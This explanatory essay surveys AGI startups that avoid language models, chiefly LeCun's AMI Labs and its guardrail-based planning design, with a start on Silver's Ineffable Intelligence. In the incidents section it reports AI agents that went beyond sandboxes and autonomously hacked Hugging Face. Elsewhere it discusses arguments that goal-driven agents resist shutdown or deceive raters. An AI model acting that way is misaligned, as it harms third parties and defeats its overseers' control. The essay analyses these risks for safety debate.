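# Safety Views and Practices of Startups Building AGI Without Language Models

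## The companies and the methods they are betting on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can learn and do most of what people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known companies pursuing either one, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build on language models, which engineers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. A smaller group of startups think language models will not lead to AGI and are building something else.

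Four of these startups have well-known founders. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs builds models that predict how the physical world will change. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build systems that learn by trial and error, without human examples. Ndea, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, combines neural networks with a search for short computer programs. John Carmack's Keen Technologies works on agents that keep learning from what they sense and do. The method affects safety because it determines where a system's goals come from. The system may learn them from text that people wrote, or an engineer may define them as a number for the system to raise or lower.

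### Four ways to stack cups

Suppose someone wants a machine to stack three plastic cups of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom.

To build a language model, engineers split an enormous body of writing into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and have a neural network assign a probability to every possible next token. After each guess, they adjust the network's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token.) Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, and reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Given a request about the cups, the finished model produces instructions, such as turning the largest cup upside down and putting the middle one on top. Many current models also take in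 images, so a developer can connect one to a camera and have it send commands to a robot arm. The model's knowledge that wide cups make steady bases comes mostly from things people wrote or photographed.

A world model learns to predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A planner can hold the model's predictions against a goal, such as stacking cups with a robot arm. It uses the model to predict the outcomes of many possible sequences of arm movements, scores each outcome by, for example, how close it is to a finished stack, and sends the sequence with the best score to the arm. If the model predicts that a cup released two centimetres off centre will fall, the planner discards that movement before the arm moves.

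Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*, traces much of the present work to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent practised inside a learned simulation of its environment. Researchers now use the term "world model" for different things. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, a survey for the French data protection authority, includes systems that generate playable video game scenes and others that generate three-dimensional rooms. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), does not have to generate pictures. One network, the encoder, turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers that summarises it abstractly. Another network predicts the summary of what comes next, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the encoder's summary of what actually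 came next. The summary can leave out details that are unpredictable and useless, such as the movement of leaves on a tree or the glint on a plastic cup.

An encoder that gave every video the same summary would make prediction perfectly accurate but useless, so JEPA researchers add a mechanism that forces the summaries to differ. The method works at scale. Chatellier recounts that researchers at Meta and the Montreal institute Mila trained V-JEPA 2, which they published in June 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict the summaries of masked segments.

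In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. It usually learns to increase a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the cup example, an engineer might simulate an arm and some cups, and give one point for every cup that still rests on a larger one after five seconds. At first the arm moves haphazardly and scores nothing. Eventually it places a cup correctly by chance, the movements that led to the point become slightly more likely, and after a great many attempts the arm stacks the cups reliably.

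"Without human data" means that the system learns stacking without human demonstrations or text about it, though people still supply the simulator and the reward. Silver's AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess and Go this way, from the rules and games against itself. AlphaStar, DeepMind's later program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began with recordings of human matches. StarCraft has a vast number of possible moves and a match takes thousands of steps, so random play rarely earns a reward. The everyday world has even more possible actions and longer tasks, and it has no built-in score.

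Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that implements a given specification (Fitzgerald, 2020, *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*). The specification can be a handful of examples, such as three pairs of pictures, each showing scattered cups and the stack that someone made of them. The system then searches for a short program that turns the first picture into the second in every pair. Such a program could sort the cups by width, put down the widest, and place each remaining cup on the one before. A program that does this for three cups will also do it for thirty, and a person can read it.

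The search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With twenty basic operations, there are 400 programs of two steps and about ten trillion of ten steps, so researchers need ways to skip nearly all of them. Ndea's approach is to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which can quickly predict which programs are worth trying.

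A small project from outside the company, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, gives some idea of what each half contributes. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program searcher with no neural network, and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them does not measure what the neural half added.

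The four methods can also be combined. Language-model developers use reinforcement learning heavily, and an agent can learn by trial and error inside a world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did. The startups differ from the large laboratories in which method they expect to contribute most to AGI.

### The four companies

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) began in Paris in December 2025. Its executive chairman is LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had spent more than twelve years at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that he chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced a $1.03 billion funding round in March, with backers including Jeff Bezos's investment office, Nvidia and Samsung. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises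 $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the company's valuation as $3.5 billion before the new money, while Sacra's company profile, *AMI Labs*, gives about $4.5 billion with it included.

AMI's work so far is research. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues released H-JEPA, which stacks several world models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it a subgoal. Using three levels raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate in a maze test from 18 to 73 percent, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, a site that tracks the company. All five authors gave AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by its staff had ties to previous employers such as Meta. The same site covers RoboJEPA, a project that scaled JEPA predictors to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) across several kinds of robot.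 Its developers report that planning improves predictably with computing power. If that holds up, AMI will have the same reason as language-model companies to keep buying more chips.

Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set up the London company Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, according to the British company register, as reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. He had led its work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A spokesperson described Rose as a friend who helped get the company running and then became an adviser.

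In April 2026 investors put $1.1 billion into Silver's company at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a startup's first substantial fundraising) to date. By September Silver had added six cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported in June that the company would run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres.

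Ndea is much smaller. Y Combinator's *Ndea*, an entry in the startup investor's directory, lists a team of 15 and a founding year of 2024. Chollet, a former Google engineer, wrote the widely used programming library Keras and devised the ARC-AGI tests. Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier. Ndea's stated purpose is to build AGI that can make scientific discoveries by itself, and its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis.

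Keen Technologies is the oldest of the four and has announced the least funding. Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake* and later worked on virtual reality at Meta, founded it in 2022 with an initial round of $20 million. In *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) announced that Carmack was working with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, towards a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton and his collaborator Khurram Javed had left to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Older descriptions of Keen that are based on Sutton's research plan may therefore no longer be accurate.

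| Company | Founders | Began | Money raised | Staff | Stage of work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun and others | December 2025 | $1.03 billion | At least 27, the number that The French Tech Journal listed by name in mid-2026 | Research papers and robot experiments |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, with six later "cofounders" | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | Seven named leaders; no public total | Hiring and setting up computing |
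| Ndea | François Chollet, Mike Knoop | 2024 | No public figure | About 15 | Early research |
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack | 2022 | $20 million, announced in 2022 | No public figure | Research toward a 2030 prototype |

### Why the founders doubt language models

LeCun objects that text carries too little information about the physical world for a system trained on it to foresee what its actions will do. In a lecture that Goldman quotes, he called such systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and in July 2026 he was still describing them as a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI Labs adds on its website that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so predicting the next piece of data works much less well for video than for words. LeCun has recently offered evidence for his view in a study posted with Randall Balestriero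 on 29 October. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, the study reports that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This finding concerns what the models have learned internally and leaves open which would be more useful for a given job.

Silver argues that human writing contains only what people have already worked out, so a system must learn from its own experience to go well beyond them. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM" (LLM stands for large language model) and the systems it hopes to build "superlearners".

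Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn a new skill from little experience, while language models mostly reapply patterns from their training. He has said that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, an earlier remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated in October. That claim is harder to defend given that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's own series, according to results collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

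Carmack's doubt is the least specific. He thinks the field follows fashions that may delay important breakthroughs, and he centres his own work on agency and learning over time, as he explained in Amii's announcement.

The founders describe their goals differently. Silver's company says it is building superintelligence, while Ndea and Keen say they are building AGI. LeCun rejects the term AGI because he regards human intelligence as specialised, and so a poor model of "general" intelligence. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", though he also speaks of human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he says that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. heise online's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* contrasts AMI's aims with the "superintelligence" that Meta says it is pursuing.

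Some researchers who doubt that language models will lead to AGI still use them. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos, and The French Tech Journal lists a founding member of AMI's team who works on a version of JEPA that handles both vision and language. Case and Danger used Anthropic's Claude to help with the code and research for AlexNot, which contains no neural network.

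### Views, practice and scrutiny

A founder's opinion about risk is poor evidence of what his company does. LeCun told an audience in Paris that AI systems should be "controllable and safe by design", according to a transcript on Language Log. That is what he wants from his architecture, and one can ask whether his argument for it is sound. A company's practices are a separate matter, and include whether it employs people to work on safety, publishes rules about dangerous abilities, or tests systems before letting others use them. Outside scrutiny is a third matter, and covers what a regulator, rating organisation or independent tester can demand or examine without taking the company's word for it.

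Views on safety do not always match practices. Someone who thinks the danger is remote may still run careful tests, and someone who speaks gravely about superintelligence may run a company that has published no safety rules. AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which in LeCun's usage are fixed costs or constraints that every plan must satisfy, whatever the task. This is a design aim for now, and would become practice once the company built a system with such guardrails and reported what happened when a profitable plan conflicted with one. Independent testers would also need a working system that they could run themselves, and a company still at the research stage may not have one.

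## Yann LeCun and AMI Labs: safety by design

LeCun regards AI safety as a difficult engineering problem that people can solve. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He called such fears "preposterous" in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun* and "complete B.S." in 2024, as TechSpot reported. He held this view well before he had a startup to promote, although he worked for Meta at the time and admitted to TIME that this coloured his opinion "to some extent".

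LeCun's confidence comes partly from his beliefs about motives and engineering. The rest comes from a design he published in 2022, in which a machine predicts the results of its actions and checks them against fixed objectives before acting.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Yoshua Bengio, had wrongly concluded that a more intelligent entity will want to take over the world. He said the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent. He thinks evolution gave the desire to dominate to species that live in social hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but not social, and in his account they have no wish to dominate anyone. (Male orangutans do fight over mates, so the example is loose, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Engineers do not have to repeat that evolutionary history when they build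 a machine. In a December 2023 interview with WIRED, which AIPressRoom reproduced, he said AI systems will not have human motives because "We'll design them not to."

The best version of this argument is that what a system can do is separate from what it is trying to do. A robot whose world model becomes more accurate does not acquire a new objective, just as a driver who gets a better map does not get a new destination. In LeCun's architecture, engineers would build the predictor and the objective as different modules, so they could improve the predictor without changing the objective.

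Hinton, however, thinks AI could be dangerous without a drive to dominate. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. A subgoal is a step towards another goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to keep a factory running might work out that it should stop people from switching it off. WIRED's interviewer asked LeCun about a similar case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that takes over the world to make more paper clips. LeCun replied that only someone "extremely stupid" would build such a system without guardrails, and compared it to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He thus accepts that a system pursuing a single goal could do harm. His case for safety therefore depends on guardrails as well as the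 absence of a wish to dominate, and he acknowledged in the same interview that nobody had yet demonstrated an architecture with those guardrails built in.

### Airliners

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI safety is aviation. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. It took decades of fine tuning to make airliners as safe as they are. He said anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He described AI safety as a complicated engineering problem that researchers "haven't even begun to solve", because they do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system.

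In a 2025 talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun again likened the risk of AI to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. He went further in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Arguing against calls to slow AI development, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

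Engineers cannot list every fault of a machine that nobody has designed, and they learn most of what they know about safety by building, testing and repairing. So a critic who cannot see how to make superintelligence safe has not shown that it cannot be done. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers. The method worked because no single crash threatened humanity as a whole, and because investigators could find the cause before the next aircraft flew. LeCun expects the same to hold for AI because he thinks progress will be gradual and spread across many fields, with no all-powerful system appearing suddenly.

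### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was one of several incidents that year in which agents did things their developers had not intended. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them. (Fortune's headline attaches the phrase to human extinction, but in the article it refers to the incidents.)

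"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. Their developers had meant to keep them in sandboxes, closed computing environments that stop a program from reaching anything outside, but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". He said the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories do not understand the basics of cybersecurity.

If he is right, a company can fix the problem with ordinary security work, without first working out what its agents are trying to achieve. Others accept part of his diagnosis. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI safety researcher also named the laboratories' poor grasp of security as a main danger, but was far more pessimistic, concluding that AI may do "great harm to the world".

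LeCun's explanation does not fully explain why the agents went through the gap in the sandbox. Unless someone told them to attack another company, they were doing what people had asked only in the sense that they were pursuing the assigned task, by means nobody had chosen. Hinton describes current systems in almost the same terms. Ma quotes him as saying that their main concern "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". The two men disagree less about how these agents behave than about how hard it is to restrict the means they use. LeCun proposed a way to do so in his 2022 paper.

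### How the 2022 design chooses an action

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture for a machine that plans. LeCun called it a position paper and said that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere in some form, so his contribution was to combine them.

Suppose a robot arm has to stack three cups while a person's hand rests on the table. The machine would go through these steps:

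1. The encoder summarises the camera image x as the present state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of arm movements, a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each movement, and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module assigns a number to every predicted state. LeCun calls this number the energy and compares it to discomfort. The cost of the whole plan is the sum F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
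5. The actor alters the movements to bring F down, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it settles on a cheap sequence.
6. The arm makes the first movement, or the first few. The camera then takes a new picture and the cycle begins again.

LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the machine can guide the search in step 5 by calculating how a slight change in each movement would raise or lower F, then shifting all the movements in the direction that lowers it. This works for smooth quantities such as the angle of a joint. For separate choices, such as which cup to pick up first, he suggests other methods, including tree search.

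The machine makes a new plan after each movement, so it can recover from some of its mistakes. If a cup slips, the next image shows it lying on the table, and the new plan starts from there. Control engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun traces the use of such predictive models in control back to the 1950s. In his version, unlike the classical one, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

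The steps above assume that each movement has one predictable result. Real situations are less predictable, particularly when they involve other people, so LeCun wants the world model to represent several possible futures. He writes that the two essential questions in building the architecture are how to train the world model and how to make it represent those multiple futures.

### Fixed costs and learned costs

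Everything the machine does depends on C, the cost of a state. LeCun divides it into an intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable cost (TC), which he also calls the critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that rise when something pushes on it too hard, when it comes near dangerous heat or chemicals, or when its battery runs low. He also suggests social terms that could make human company and praise rewarding and people's pain unpleasant, which he likens to empathy. A machine that could change its own intrinsic cost could reduce its discomfort without fixing what caused it. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards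 bad behaviors".

The planner needs a critic because it predicts only T steps ahead. For example, if an intrinsic term penalises an overheated motor, but a fast way of stacking the cups overheats the motor just after the plan ends, the plan would receive no penalty for overheating without a critic. The critic has learned from past episodes which states tend to come before overheating, and it penalises those states.

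To train it, the machine stores each state together with the time and the intrinsic cost at that time. It later takes a stored state from time τ, looks up the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ+δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce

‖IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

which is the squared difference between the cost that actually followed and the critic's forecast of it. In this simple form the critic adds no aims of its own and only forecasts the fixed ones. LeCun also gives it a second use, however, which is to steer the machine towards subgoals through a cost that it has learned.

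The configurator, a separate module that prepares the rest of the system for each task, sets the weights u and v. The intrinsic terms therefore keep their form, but their influence varies from task to task, and a term with a weight of zero has no influence. A guardrail that must hold for every task would need a weight that the configurator could not lower.

LeCun prefers objectives to detailed instructions because he thinks objectives are easier to write and work better in unexpected conditions. If someone moves the table, a robot arm that follows a programmed path will miss the cups, but one that pursues an objective can find another path.

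### Where the guardrails enter

The 2022 paper already suggests a high intrinsic cost for getting close to fire or handling dangerous tools. Meta AI's own account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs. LeCun later named the approach *Objective-Driven AI*, which became the title of a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), and began to describe the constraints as guardrails. He told TIME that engineers would hard-wire them, so that the system "by construction, cannot produce an output" that breaks one.

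In the notation of the 2022 paper, the cost of a plan would then add up two kinds of term at every predicted step, one for the task and one for each guardrail G:

F = sum over t of [Task(s[t]) + G₁(s[t]) + … + Gₘ(s[t])]

Suppose the quickest plan for stacking the cups has a task cost of 2 but would make the arm hit the person's hand, while a detour has a task cost of 5. If hitting a hand adds a penalty of 10, the quick plan's total is 12 and the machine takes the detour. If an engineer has set that penalty at only 2, the quick plan's total is 4 and the machine takes the quick plan.

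A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty of this kind. The word "cannot" is justified only if the guardrail is a constraint, so that the planner rejects every plan in which the arm is predicted to touch the hand, however well the plan handles the cups. Mathematicians use "subject to" to introduce constraints, so AMI's phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests that the company intends this stricter version. The planner then also needs a harmless fallback, such as keeping the arm still, for when the hand blocks every route.

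LeCun told TIME that designing the guardrails is less difficult than people make out, because it resembles designing laws. Societies govern people and companies with imperfect laws, and amend them when someone finds a loophole. But societies also have judges who can decide what a law was meant to prevent, whereas a planner has only the formula. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the intrinsic cost poses a hard technical problem that nobody has solved.

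### "By construction"

In April 2025 LeCun told Newsweek that his systems would be controllable because people would set their goals, and achieving those goals would be, "by construction, the only thing they can do". Chat AI News' *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025) reproduced the remark, which was conditional on LeCun and his colleagues first making the approach work within three to five years.

The strongest part of the claim is that LeCun's design applies the objective each time the machine plans. Engineers who want the arm to stay further from people can change a number in the guardrail, and the next plan will keep to the new distance without any retraining. They can also read and correct the list of costs, which does not exist in a system that learned its behaviour from examples. If they record the states that the machine predicted for a plan, they can see why the machine chose it.

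Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. The planner chooses the sequence that scores best according to its own predictions, and either the search or the predictions may be poor. In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported that a new system for planning with a JEPA world model succeeded in 89.7 percent of trials on tasks that involve physical contact with objects, compared with 28.6 percent for earlier JEPA planners. The system also raised the success rate on tasks that require long sequences of actions from 10.9 to 46.2 percent, and it planned about 32 times faster. That is a large improvement for one paper, but the system still fails more than half of the long tasks. Failing to finish a stack of cups is harmless, but the same prediction errors could lead a planner to choose a movement that violates a guardrail.

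The 2022 design also lets the machine act without planning. Planning is slow and occupies the whole world model, so the machine trains a faster network, called a policy, to imitate the planner's choices. The policy then chooses an action directly from the present state. LeCun calls this Mode-1, and planning Mode-2. Mode-1 uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose an action, so no guardrail checks the action beforehand. LeWAM offers both options in a single model. Any guarantee "by construction" can cover only the planned actions, unless engineers make the machine run the policy's suggestions through the planner as well.

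### His case against language models

LeCun thinks language models lack the parts needed for a guarantee. He told Newsweek, in an interview excerpted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token before producing the next. He calls this reactive and compares it to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. In the 2022 paper's terms, a language model always operates in Mode-1.

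His complaint that language models cannot foresee the results of their actions matters more for safety. He repeated it in a 2026 interview that the French Tech Journal summarised. If a system does not predict outcomes, it cannot check them against a guardrail. Developers can only train it on examples of good behaviour and hope that the training carries over to requests they did not think of. This is why he said, in the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, that he wants systems that are safe by design and "not by fine-tuning". He thinks that giving language models the power to act makes the problem worse. At Davos in January 2026 he called agents built on them "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026).

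Part of this is out of date. The computation per token is fixed, but current models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so a harder problem can get far more computation than an easy one. Developers also have the models draft and check plans. In Seoul, LeCun himself made an exception for mathematics and software, saying that in other fields today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. The point about guarantees holds up better, because fine-tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but nobody can examine a trained language model and list the things it will never do.

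His view of the danger is also milder than "recipe for disaster" suggests. 박 reports that he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks fine-tuning is good enough for a chatbot, whose answers a person reads before anything happens, but inadequate for an agent that acts by itself. If so, he shares a concern about agents with the people he accuses of exaggeration, but unlike them he expects a change of architecture to remove the danger.

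### Should AI have goals at all?

LeCun wants to make AI safe by giving it the right goals, while Yoshua Bengio wants to find out how useful AI can be without goals. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Such a system would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a given statement is to be true, without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

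Bengio's reasons go beyond the idea that intelligent things like to dominate. An agent can rarely achieve its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist being switched off. Developers also find it very hard to specify a goal precisely enough that the most effective way to achieve it is one they would accept. And a system trained to earn people's approval may learn to deceive them when that earns more of it. He thinks a predictor without goals would avoid these problems and could still help to control agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the operators would block the action if the estimate was too high.

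LeCun told WIRED, in an interview AIPressRoom reproduced, that giving AI systems drives, or goals, is "the only way to make them controllable and safe". A robot arm or chemical plant controller also has to choose its next action many times a minute, so it cannot give a person a list of probabilities and wait for a decision each time. If useful machines are going to act anyway, LeCun wants them to pursue an objective that engineers wrote down.

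LeCun's and Bengio's proposals have more in common than their dispute suggests. Both want a machine that understands the world well enough to predict what an action will do, and both want the prediction checked before anyone carries out the action. Roughly, Bengio would keep the encoder and the world model from LeCun's diagram and leave out the actor. They disagree about whether anyone can write a cost function that still produces acceptable behavior when a system much more capable than its designers looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. LeCun expects this to be about as hard as writing laws. Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to do it. If he is right, a better world model makes a badly written cost function more dangerous, because the planner gets better at finding plans that score well for the wrong reasons. LeCun told TIME that Hinton and Bengio "cannot imagine how to make those systems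 safe". That is unfair to Bengio at least, who has his own design and has given a reason for rejecting LeCun's.

### What AMI promises

AMI Labs has adopted its chairman's language. Its website lists four properties that its systems will have, the last of which is "controllable and safe". Its launch announcement in March 2026 used the same words. Neither text gives an example of a guardrail, explains who would choose the guardrails or mentions superintelligence.

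On its website, AMI says it wants to work where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", and names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. It also promises open publications and open-source software. The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans.

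Industrial control suits LeCun's design best. Refineries and chemical plants have used model-predictive control for decades, with fixed limits on temperature and pressure. An engineer can write such a guardrail in one line because the limit is a number and a sensor measures the quantity. A learned world model could extend the method to processes too complicated to describe in equations. Healthcare is harder because "do not harm the patient" doesn't translate directly into a constraint on predicted states the way "keep the pressure below 40 bar" does. It requires judgements about side effects, consent and the patient's preferences, and doctors disagree about these.

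LeCun has said little about who should make such judgements. In a 2026 interview that Celebs Over 50's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* copied, he said that neither he nor Dario Amodei, Sam Altman or Elon Musk "has any legitimacy to decide for society" which uses of AI are good or bad. That fits his comparison of guardrails with laws, which legislatures write and companies obey. But a legislature cannot write a cost function for a robot that does not exist yet. Until a legislature does write one, AMI's engineers and customers will decide what its systems must never do.

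## David Silver and Ineffable Intelligence: learning from reward in simulated worlds

David Silver is openly trying to build superintelligence, and his company's mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). He has discussed the dangers mainly in a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, written before he started the company, and in an April 2026 interview with WIRED. He accepts that learning from experience makes some risks worse, but he also thinks that people could correct an agent's reward as it learns, and that developers could watch its behaviour in simulation before it acts in the world.

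### The superlearner

Silver calls the system he wants to build a "superlearner". Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, that it would have no human examples to imitate. It would begin with elementary motor skills and eventually work out language, science and mathematics for itself. It would have to learn how cups fall, for example, by dropping many of them in simulation.

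Developers would build a simulated world, choose a reward and let the agent learn by trial and error. The agent produces its own training data, so the supply does not run out, and the data can get harder as the agent improves.

Silver's earlier systems needed less and less human help, but some still needed a little. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. A superlearner would have to learn without the human proofs.

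Outsiders know very little about how the work is going. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* reports that the company started up its computing cluster in June 2026 and had published no papers, demonstrations or benchmark results. The forecasters' median date for a first public result is February 2028, and they think it will most likely involve games or other simulated environments. In November the company was advertising a job in "Simulated Universes", according to Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026). FutureSearch also reports that WIRED found Silver "cagey" about what those simulations are.

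### AlphaZero as the precedent

AlphaZero is the best evidence that a machine can go beyond people without copying them. Its neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program uses these numbers to explore hundreds of possible continuations. The exploration gives it an improved set of move probabilities, π. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

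(z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p

together with a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part makes the forecast of the result more accurate. The second makes the network's first guesses resemble the moves that it preferred after exploring. For example, the network might give a knight sacrifice a probability of 2 percent, and the exploration might show that the sacrifice usually wins and raise it to 40 percent. After training, the network will take similar sacrifices more seriously from the start, so the next exploration begins from a better place.

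Huang and Lin give figures for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that came just before AlphaZero. They say its rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 on the Elo scale once Silver's team removed the human games. On that scale, a player who is D points stronger should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker program would score about one point in every 1,800 games. (The team had also redesigned the network, so the missing human games do not account for the whole improvement.)

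Chess and Go suit this method unusually well. The rules fully define each game, so a simulator can copy it perfectly, and winning is exactly what the designers want. Silver and Sutton admit that agents of this type never advanced to "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". A superlearner meant to do science or help people would have to handle such problems, and somebody would have to decide what to reward.

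### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured results, and call such rewards "grounded". Developers of language models often ask a person to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which limits the system to ideas the judge can appreciate. According to Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, went against two thousand years of Go scholarship. A human judge might well have marked it down. A grounded reward would use exam results for a language tutor, or the measured strength of a new material for a scientific agent. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

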